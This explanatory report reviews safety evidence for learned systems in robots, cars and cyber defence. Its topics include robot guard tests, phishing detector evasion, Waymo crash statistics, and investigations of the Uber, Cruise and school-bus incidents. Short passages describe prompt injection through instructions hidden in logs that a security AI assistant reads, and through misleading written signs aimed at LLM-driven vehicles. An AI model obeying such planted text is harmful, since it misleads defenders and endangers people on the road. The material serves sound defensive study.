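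Separate guard programs often miss harm that an instruction only implies. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), the robot completed the task without the guard raising an alarm in 66 to 97 percent of runs with such instructions. Most guards could bring that share below half for the subtlest instructions only by flagging about 10 percent of harmless ones, which would soon annoy users. One robot model never completed a task when the instruction included a sentence giving a reason, whether the reason was harmful or harmless. The added sentence caused the failures, so they don't show that the model was safe.

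Training the robot's own model to refuse hazardous tasks has produced the best results so far. *HazardArena* (2026) tested a real robot arm on five kinds of task, with 100 trials for each instruction. After training on safe tasks only, the arm completed 46 percent of the safe tasks and 39.6 percent of the hazardous ones. Its failures on hazardous tasks were probably due to lack of skill, so a more skilful arm with the same training would be more dangerous. Adding refusals to the training reduced the completion rate for hazardous tasks to 0.4 percent and left the rate for safe tasks about the same.

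*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) includes a test in which a simulated attacker can see the safeguard's internal state and tries to work around it. The results above don't cover attackers who study the safeguard in order to evade it.

### What phishers do

Researchers can observe real attackers by studying phishing websites, which imitate a bank or a shop to steal passwords. Experiments on cars and robots rarely involve such attackers. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing sites. Many laboratory attacks rely on a *gradient*, which measures how much each small change to an input would alter the model's output.

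In July 2022, the company's detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts then had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small subset of the rest and found simple tricks that phishers have used for decades, with no sign that the attackers had used gradients to craft the pages. They also found no incidents caused by adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures.

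They acknowledge that this doesn't prove that attackers never compute gradients. The sample also contains only pages that left the detector unsure, so it would miss fully successful attacks. Those would make the detector confident that a page is harmless, and the experts would never have received the page.

In their account, an attacker has to get past four layers in Facebook's spam filter. The upper layers stop large-scale attempts, including repeated trial and error, so few messages reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The sender gets no immediate feedback and may not know that a model was involved. ELSA's malware contest, by contrast, gave the attacker a score after every attempt.

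Ji, Lee and colleagues used a much larger sample in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2025). They ran seven detectors on real phishing sites drawn from a collection of 451,000, and report that the detectors performed 20.7 percent worse than on selected test data. One detector, PhishZoo, caught 78 percent of phishing pages but was useless because it also flagged 93 percent of harmless ones. Many successful evasions were simple changes to a page's appearance. Others exploited the sequence of steps a detector follows to examine a page, so some phishers may know more about detectors than the 2022 sample suggests.

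A phishing page that evades a detector must still fool a person to do harm. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, showed 126 people pages that had evaded a commercial detector, without telling them the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived nearly everyone, including IT experts, while others were easy to recognise. Counting evasions therefore overstates the harm, and a company could first fix its detector for the pages that also fool people.

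### Misleading text for AI assistants

An intruder can mislead a security team's AI assistant by hiding instructions in logs. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) explains that logs are more exposed to this than documents or web pages, which the victim has to open first. Logs routinely record the intruder's own requests, so the attack itself delivers the misleading text. The assistant can't ignore that text because it is also the evidence. These experiments can show that assistants are vulnerable, but not how often intruders use this attack.

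Vehicles that use language models have a similar weakness. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested misleading written signs on AI agents that land drones, drive, and track objects from the air, and on a real robotic vehicle. Altered stop signs rarely worked on more than one car, possibly because they exploit quirks of a particular network. A written instruction could work more widely because it exploits the ability to read, which all these language models share. The sign tests on commercial cars may therefore understate the risk to future cars that drive with the help of a language model.

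### The dispute over realistic opponents

Sceptics argue that such experiments assume opponents who hardly exist. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews well-known "real-world" cases and finds that researchers carried out some of them without malice, and that it is unclear who else would want to. Anyone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can remove the sign. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case about network intrusion detectors. Outsiders can't see the model or query it freely, and they can't change one property of network traffic without changing others. The paper considers simple changes made without any knowledge of the model to be the more practical threat.

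Other researchers reply that an attacker doesn't need gradients to find the same weaknesses. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could make random changes and keep the ones that work. Laboratory rules can also make an attack harder than it would be in practice. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) notes that researchers usually require changes that people can't see, but criminals don't have to meet that requirement. Wang and colleagues defeated one car's stop-sign recognition every time with public models and no inside knowledge.

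The sceptics are right that a success rate in an experiment is not a probability of harm, because it leaves out how many people would try the attack, what they would gain and what else would stop them. But a manufacturer can repair a fault that appears in every run without knowing that probability, and Wang and colleagues reported the one they found to the carmaker. The objection is also weak for the robots that Sun and colleagues tested, because an ordinary user could give the same instructions without meaning harm.

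For cyber defence, the main unknown is how much time and money an attack on machine learning takes. Criminals choose the least demanding method that works, which for now is usually an old trick. In a 2021 phishing contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, the winning team needed 320 attempts to fool the detectors but was the last to finish, while the team in third place needed 608 and finished first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually count attempts, which leaves out the attacker's time, and that may matter more. AI tools that do the skilled work could quickly reduce that time. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars.

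## Safety records of systems in everyday use

An attack experiment can show that a car misses a doctored sign, but not how often people get hurt. Operating records show the harm that occurred in everyday use. They also cover situations that nobody thought to test and the reactions of people who did not know they were providing evidence. The most detailed public record comes from Waymo, a robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026.

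### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

Crashes per mile for robotaxis and for people are usually measured on different roads, which can make the comparison misleading. Suppose people have one crash per million miles on motorways and four on city streets, and drive half their miles on each. Their overall rate is 2.5 crashes per million miles. A driving system that is exactly as safe as they are on each kind of road, but does 90 percent of its miles on motorways, has a rate of 1.3. That is 48 percent lower only because the system drives a larger share of its miles on motorways.

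Waymo's researchers leave motorways out of the crash figures for human drivers. They also weight the human crash rate in each part of a city by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. They can't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

The two rates must also count the same thing. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi that collides with someone after 100 miles has done no worse than either of them. The human rate therefore has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. American police data show about 1.8 crashed vehicles per crash, so counting crashes would make a robotaxi look almost twice as dangerous as an equally safe human driver.

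Police records also miss many human crashes, while robotaxi companies must report theirs. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety agency, estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes never reach the police. If u is this share, r_car the robotaxi's rate and r_human the human rate in police records, then

reduction = 1 − r_car × (1 − u) / r_human

In Phoenix, Waymo cars have 0.56 injury crashes per million miles. The human rate is 1.95 with the correction, so Waymo's rate is 71 percent lower. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 1.33, and Waymo's would still be 58 percent lower.

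Researchers also have to choose which crashes to count. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites federal records of 797 Waymo crashes in six months, but that total is hard to interpret by itself because many of these contacts are tiny. In 41 percent of the collisions Waymo has reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph, and there is no reliable rate of such bumps for human drivers. Injuries are easier to compare. Airbag deployments are better still in one respect, because it is clear whether an airbag inflated, whereas one company may record a complaint of neck pain that another overlooks.

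### Waymo's results

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the main peer-reviewed study. It is by Waymo's own researchers and covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. They found statistically significant reductions, relative to human benchmarks, in injury crashes, airbag crashes and crashes with suspected serious injuries. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes (95 percent confidence interval, 87 to 99 percent) and 91 percent fewer airbag crashes.

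Waymo has since applied the same method to almost five times as many miles:

| Outcome, to June 2026 | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag inflates in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

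The last row is based on three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 predicted from the human rate. Assuming the human rate is correct, the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 85 to 99 percent, because so small a count can vary widely by chance. Waymo takes the severity of these injuries from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If three of the unknown cases also belonged in this row, the reduction would fall to 90 percent.

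Waymo's improvement over human drivers varies widely by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. Front-to-rear crashes therefore make up about 17 percent of the human total but 48 percent of Waymo's, even though Waymo has about half as many per mile. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares such shares for all companies that report driverless crashes in the United States. This method doesn't require mileage data, but it can't show whether any company's cars crash more or less often than people do.

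### Independent checks and criticism

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, dealt with unreported crashes differently. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) narrowed 1,692 federal records from 2021 to 2024 to 736 distinct crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They read the description of each crash and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 159 of them to the police. Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

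Over 50 million miles, Waymo cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 percent (confidence interval 60 to 75 percent). Injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent. Waymo cars rear-ended other cars 91 percent less often. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo cars 40 percent less often, although the confidence interval for this figure just includes zero. This evidence from the road is useful because a simulator may not predict how people react to a car that brakes at odd moments.

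The judgments were subjective, and companies had blacked out parts of nearly all the descriptions. Teoh and colleagues counted doubtful cases as reportable, which biases the comparison against Waymo. Some results are based on very few crashes. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 percent higher than human drivers', but that estimate is based on three crashes, and its interval runs from 62 percent lower to almost four times as high.

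Waymo's human benchmark closely matches the IIHS figures in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but is more than three times as high in San Francisco. After correction for unreported crashes, the IIHS human injury rate per million miles is 1.96 in Phoenix, compared with Waymo's benchmark of 1.95, and 2.54 in Los Angeles, compared with 2.49. In San Francisco, the corrected IIHS rate is 1.87 and Waymo's benchmark is 6.71.

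Part of the difference comes from geography, because the IIHS area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense streets where its cars drive. Teoh and colleagues also suspect an error in the region's 2024 mileage. Still, a factor of 3.6 is large, and it affects Waymo's overall result because the Bay Area accounts for 30 percent of the miles and about 59 percent of the injury crashes that Waymo says it avoided. Using the IIHS rate there would lower Waymo's reduction in the Bay Area from 90 to 64 percent, and its overall reduction from 82 to about 71 percent. Waymo would still have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the 82 percent figure is an estimate that depends on the benchmark.

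Insurance claims are another check, because the other party in a crash has a financial reason to file a claim. Waymo cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that covered about 25 million miles and found 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for bodily injury. The study is less independent than the IIHS study because Waymo staff took part.

This study also found that Waymo had 86 percent fewer property claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference between Waymo and human drivers, at least in claims. This bears on an objection, reported by Infobae, that comparing new robotaxis with an ageing human fleet mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works.

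Empty robotaxis also lower Waymo's injury rate, because they have nobody inside to injure. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo cars had no occupants, and 81 percent of the empty cars' crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent for occupied cars. This can't explain the airbag results, since the airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. In simulations, Waymo compares its software with an attentive, sober driver, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that overall safety statistics can serve as public relations and play down minor incidents and traffic jams. For example, a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance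 may do serious harm, but crash rates won't include it if the robotaxi doesn't hit anything.

### Whether the record settles fatal crashes

Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. Its fleet has driven nearly the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but that calculation assumed no deaths. The Arizona Daily Star's report *Data* describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist died after running into the back of a Waymo car, falling and being hit by another vehicle. Crash rates for both robotaxis and human drivers include such cases regardless of who was at fault.

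As a rough benchmark, human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about six over the 271 million miles Waymo has driven. Waymo's category for serious injury or death contains three crashes, so at most three were fatal, unless a missing police report adds another. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 1.7 percent chance of at most one fatal crash over that distance, and a 15 percent chance of at most three.

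The estimate of six expected fatal crashes may be too high. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS sample happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes, and slow streets probably have fewer deaths per mile. If the human rate on Waymo's streets is half the rate used for that estimate, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 20 percent chance of at most one fatal crash. The record so far is encouraging, but it doesn't settle whether Waymo's fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers.

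### Software updates and chosen roads

Waymo's totals combine all the software versions its cars have used, so they can hide the effect of a single update. The fleet added about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, or 17 million a month. Suppose an update doubled the injury rate during the last month. The overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, which hardly anyone would notice, but that month's figures would show about 23 injury crashes instead of 11. Serious injuries are too rare for monthly monitoring, since at the current rate there is about one every five months.

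The record also covers only places and conditions that the company chose. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped, and none of the five areas gets much snow. In May 2026, Waymo paused its motorway service because of problems with construction sites. Pausing was sensible, but it also means that a good record provides little evidence of how the cars would handle situations the company avoids.

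Waymo supplies its own mileage figures, but the crash data come from reports that federal law requires, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculations. The company still decides what to emphasise. According to its release notes (Waymo, 2025), the main page switched to showing the most serious outcomes in June 2025. There are good reasons for this change, but less serious outcomes now appear only in the downloads.

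### Other operators and the American reporting rules

Other companies publish much less than Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that companies must report crashes but not mileage, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. The IIHS sample includes 50 reportable crashes for Cruise, which has since stopped operating driverless cars, and 10 for Zoox, but nobody can tell whether 10 is high or low without knowing how far Zoox's cars drove.

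*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used mileage data collected by California to compare the two largest services in San Francisco. Cruise had a higher crash rate than Waymo. The mileage was small, about 1 million driverless miles for Waymo and 750,000 for Cruise, but the result is a good reason not to treat Waymo's record as evidence about self-driving cars in general.

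Tesla publishes the average distance between crashes for cars using its driver-assistance software. The driver has to supervise the software, so the figures measure the two together. Drivers also choose where to switch the software on, which can produce the same misleading comparison as in the motorway example. American reporting rules don't cover robotaxi services in China, so their crashes don't appear in the federal data, and outsiders can't repeat the IIHS analysis for them.

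The American crash-reporting rules come from an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021, which originally covered any physical contact. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025 and brought the property-damage threshold closer to the one for police reports. The law firm Sidley says in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* that the amendment significantly eases some obligations. According to a 2026 NHTSA notice, companies must report certain crashes within five days and other crashes of automated vehicles monthly.

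The change makes the data easier to compare with crashes involving human drivers but harder to compare over time, because a drop in reports after June 2025 may only reflect the higher threshold. The amendment also removed the postcode from the reporting form, and NHTSA restored it that September. Earlier reports sometimes mixed up automated driving and driver assistance, and NHTSA is working with companies to correct these errors.

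The largest gap in the records is still mileage. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report it by month and place, and to state whether a person was supervising in the car or remotely. They consider their own method unsustainable because three people can't keep reading every crash description as fleets grow. Reporting mileage would take companies little extra work, since they already know how far their cars drive.

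### Injuries from robots

Workplace registers record injuries from robots, but not how long people spent near them. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) found 41 deaths in a national register, most involving stationary robots. Without hours of exposure, this count can't be converted into a rate. Suppose one factory has two injuries in a year in which people spent 1,000 hours within reach of a moving robot, and another has ten injuries in 100,000 hours. The first is 20 times as dangerous per hour, although it recorded fewer injuries.

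Such registers were also not designed to separate learned from programmed robots. An entry may record that an arm struck a worker, but not whether a neural network or a fixed program controlled the arm. The 41 deaths occurred when factory robots mostly ran fixed programs, so they are weak evidence about robots that learn from demonstrations. Many newer robots are also meant to work without the fences that usually surrounded older ones.

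Even a good injury rate can be hard to interpret in warehouses that use robots. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, a study of Amazon warehouses by Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, found fewer severe injuries but more minor ones where robots were in use. A robot that brings shelves to a worker saves her a long walk and some heavy work, but she may then repeat the same reaching movement much faster. If this makes her shoulder sore, it counts as a warehouse injury although no robot touched her. Comparing total injuries is useful for measuring how the robots changed the work, but gives little evidence of how well they avoid people.

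A useful safety record for humanoid robots would measure exposure in hours within reach of a person, rather than in machines sold or boxes moved. It would also include the software version, the number and force of contacts, and the number of times a person had to jump aside or press the emergency stop, since a robot may have caused few injuries because its co-workers were alert. These records will be harder to collect in homes than in factories because homes have no safety officer to report minor injuries.

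### Alarms and undetected attacks

In cyber defence, the people who handle a detector's alarms are a good source of evidence. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from security operations centres, where analysts monitor a company's alarms. The practitioners confirmed that false alarms were very common, but many of the alarms they called false were technically correct and had a harmless explanation. For example, an administrator testing the company's passwords may behave exactly like an intruder.

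A better classifier may not prevent such false alarms, because network traffic often lacks the information needed to recognise them, such as whether an administrator arranged a test. The study collected people's experiences rather than counting alarms, so the figure in its title is not a measured false positive rate.

If an analyst needs ten minutes per alarm, she can check 48 in an eight-hour day, so the hundred false alarms a day in Axelsson's small installation would keep two people busy. An analyst who falls behind may check each alarm less carefully or switch off the noisiest rules, so a detector with a good detection rate in the laboratory may catch fewer attacks in practice.

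Missed cyber attacks are much harder to observe than car crashes, because a successful intruder may leave no sign that anyone notices. This makes it hard to tell when a detector is becoming less effective over time. Suppose a company faces 1,000 attacks a month and the share its detector catches drops from 90 to 60 percent. Recorded attacks fall from 900 to 600 a month, and managers may conclude that attackers have lost interest.

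A company can check a random sample of the files its detector lets through. If experts examine 3,000 of them and find nothing malicious, they can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 is malicious. A company that passes a million files a day could still be letting through up to 1,000 malicious files daily. The company can also rescan old files as researchers identify new malware. This reveals some past misses, but only after the damage is done and only for malware that has since been identified.

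Two detectors together allow an estimate of what both missed. If one finds n₁ attacks, the other finds n₂, and m attacks appear on both lists, then

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the detectors find 60 and 50 attacks, with 30 in common. The estimated total is 100. The two lists contain 80 different attacks, so both detectors missed about 20. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The method assumes that the detectors miss attacks independently, which is doubtful if both were trained on similar malware. If another 100 attacks are disguised so that neither detector finds them, the estimate is still 100.

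## Investigated failures and what they revealed

Investigators reconstruct individual crashes from recorded data, often to the fraction of a second, to find causes that a crash rate can't show. They sometimes find faults that nobody had thought to test for. The most detailed public accounts concern self-driving cars. Accounts of robot accidents are much less detailed, and the most instructive cyber cases involve harm done by the defenders' own software and tests.

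### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The main source is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent American agency that investigates accidents.

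The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. Even within its own limits on braking, it could have stopped in about 40 metres. But the software never recognised her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
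| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and its earlier positions. Whenever the type changed, it discarded those positions and predicted that the object would do what objects of the new type usually do, which for vehicles and bicycles is to follow their lane. Two positions a second apart are enough to show that something is crossing the road at walking pace, but the software kept discarding the first. The design did not account for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing. The NTSB doesn't specify how much of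 the classifier was learned, though developers generally use trained models for classification.

The rest of the system made matters worse. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking very abruptly, the software delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent violent stops for false alarms. The software did not warn the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, the software sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an unavoidable impact.

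The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when that second began. The Tempe police estimated that it could brake at an average of 9 m/s² on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had responded at once. Braking force takes a moment to build up, so the car might still have hit her, but at far less than the actual 39 mph.

Two other safeguards could have helped. Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies thought that the two radar systems might interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so the real result might have been worse. The other safeguard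 was the operator in the driver's seat, who looked down towards her phone 23 times in the last three minutes and looked up about a second before the impact.

NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and inadequate measures against *automation complacency* (the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works) as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's impaired crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight. That ranking is debatable, because a company that relies mainly on a bored person for safety should expect that person to fail. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, and NTSB itself calls such distraction a typical effect of complacency.

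A track test in which a dummy pushes a bicycle across the road would probably have exposed the fault. A test on single photographs, like BRAVO, might not have, because the fault arose over a sequence of moments. A simulator that gives the planner the correct type and position of every road user would not have exposed it either. The operating record also gave little warning. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. By the formula for failure-free testing, that supports only a claim of less than one such death in about 17,000 trips. In 33 of the cars' 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode, another vehicle had hit the Uber car.

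Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object is reclassified. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the new version would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Handling a known case is a minimum requirement, and it is weak evidence that the software would respond in time to a person pushing a pram or a loaded shopping trolley.

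### The Cruise car in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal stopped halfway because of oncoming traffic. A human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph, and she ended up in the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again towards the side of the road and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

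*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. A learned model correctly predicted that the woman would leave the robotaxi's lane before the car reached her. The car relied on that prediction to accelerate from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in its lane, which left less time to react to anything unexpected. The software also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not consider collisions between other road users, so it inferred nothing from those paths.

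After the Nissan hit the woman, the robotaxi's software repeatedly lost track of her. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have avoided her completely if it had started braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. Instead, it sped up slightly and sent its first braking command about half a second later, after travelling more than four metres. It braked because it detected something in the road ahead, but it did not link this obstacle to the woman it had just been tracking.

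The collision detector then mistook the impact for a blow to the side. After a side impact, the robotaxi was supposed to pull over to reach what the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move. The woman's legs were visible to a side camera the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify them. The car stopped because one of its wheels was slipping against her body. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over.

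Exponent found no broken hardware or software, but conceded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking. Quinn Emanuel examined how Cruise dealt with regulators and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. Cruise acknowledges that California suspended its driverless permits partly because it had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the next morning.

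Cruise staff thought it unreasonable to expect a car to foresee such a chain of events, and called it an "insane hypothetical". Koopman objects that a collision a few feet away is reason enough to slow down, whatever happens next. His argument applies even more strongly to the dragging. Developers cannot list every way a person might end up under a car, but they don't need to if the car stays put after any collision until someone has checked around and under it. Koopman suspects that Cruise preferred a quick pullover because stranded robotaxis had blocked traffic and drawn heavy criticism, but blocking a lane for a few minutes is a minor harm compared with dragging a person.

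A simple test for the dragging is to put a dummy partly under a stationary car, report a collision to the software and see whether the car moves. Most driving benchmarks have no reason to include this. NAVSIM, for instance, scores a path zero if it causes a collision, whatever the car does afterwards. A developer who ends the test at the first impact will miss any injury the car causes later.

### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

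American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, several Waymo cars stopped for such buses and then drove on while the lights were still flashing. Federal investigators opened a case that October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* lists only one source for the case, a media report about a car in Atlanta.

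NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the failure to an interaction between old and new software. Waymo cars had long had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved on. The recall report doesn't mention whether the predictor was a learned model, but in either case an update to one component caused an existing feature in another to produce traffic violations.

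The cars could still detect and avoid people, and none hit anyone. But apparently no independent safeguard kept a car stopped for as long as the bus's stop arm was out. Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October, updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and decided on a formal recall in December. The company knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault.

The violations continued after the update. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four more in Austin, Texas, by January 2026. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by the end of that month, the Austin school district had counted 23 since the start of the school year, and Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025. If any of the Atlanta cases predate the August release, that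 release can't have caused them.

One case had a quite different cause, an error by a remote human assistant. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how, on 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus, then sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Better prediction software would not have prevented this, because the car followed the assistant's answer.

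The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for the Waymo school bus incidents. Talk1370, an Austin radio station, reports that the agency added another incident, from 25 March, to its investigation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of the recall because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update was complete. The update may still have reduced the rate of incidents. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while almost a year passed between the fix and the review, so even a much lower rate could produce more incidents after the fix. But a complete remedy would have left almost no incidents. Waymo points to major improvements and no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo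 vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Violations could have continued without citations, since a citation requires somebody to record the car and report it.

Waymo also says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, whose violations in Austin once exceeded 10,000 a year but have reportedly fallen since. Five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. But a comparison also requires the number of encounters. If human drivers passed illegally in one of every 500 encounters, for example, Waymo's cars would have needed to meet 11,500 stopped buses in Austin in the same period for their 23 violations to match that rate. With fewer encounters, their rate would be worse. Waymo says it handles thousands of encounters a week nationwide, but that figure isn't specific to Austin.

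Testing each new release on recorded or simulated bus stops could have caught the original fault, if each test ran until the bus switched off its lights. A four-second test like NAVSIM's could end while the car was still waiting correctly. Remote assistants need separate testing, which Waymo could do by sending them staged questions with known answers and counting their mistakes.

### Robot accidents

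Nobody seems to have published an investigation that traces an injury to a robot's learned perception or control. But the press can easily blame a robot's perception without such an investigation, as it did after a death in South Korea in November 2023. A robot arm at a vegetable packing plant seized a man who had come to inspect it and crushed him against a conveyor belt. News outlets around the world reported that the robot had mistaken him for a box of peppers.

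The police gave the Associated Press a different account. They said the machine lifted boxes onto pallets and was not an advanced robot with artificial intelligence. Its sensors detected boxes, and security footage suggested that the man had walked up to it holding one, which probably set it off. The robot may therefore have recognised the box correctly but had no effective way to detect the person. These were early police statements, not the findings of a finished technical investigation. A test based on this account would move a dummy holding a box into the arm's reach and check that the arm stops.

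For humanoid robots with learned control, there are only allegations. In a lawsuit filed in November 2025, Robert Gruendel, formerly head of product safety at the American company Figure AI, claimed that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull and that one had malfunctioned and cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure rejected the claims and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. His allegations concern the risk of injury, and no independent body appears to have publicly tested them. Contact-force measurements by an outside laboratory would be far better evidence of whether the robots could fracture a skull than either side's statements.

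### The CrowdStrike update

The largest failure of a cyber defence in recent years began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to Falcon, its protection program for business computers. About 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, including machines at airlines, banks and hospitals. Neither an attacker nor an error by a learned model caused the crashes. CrowdStrike withdrew the rules after 78 minutes, but the affected machines kept crashing on every restart, and many needed a technician to delete the rules file by hand.

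According to CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis of August 2024, the new rules used 21 pieces of information about each event, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the twenty-first, it read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed. Earlier rules had accepted any value in the last position, so the program had never needed to read it, and the tests had passed. The software that checked new rules before release also assumed that 21 values would be available.

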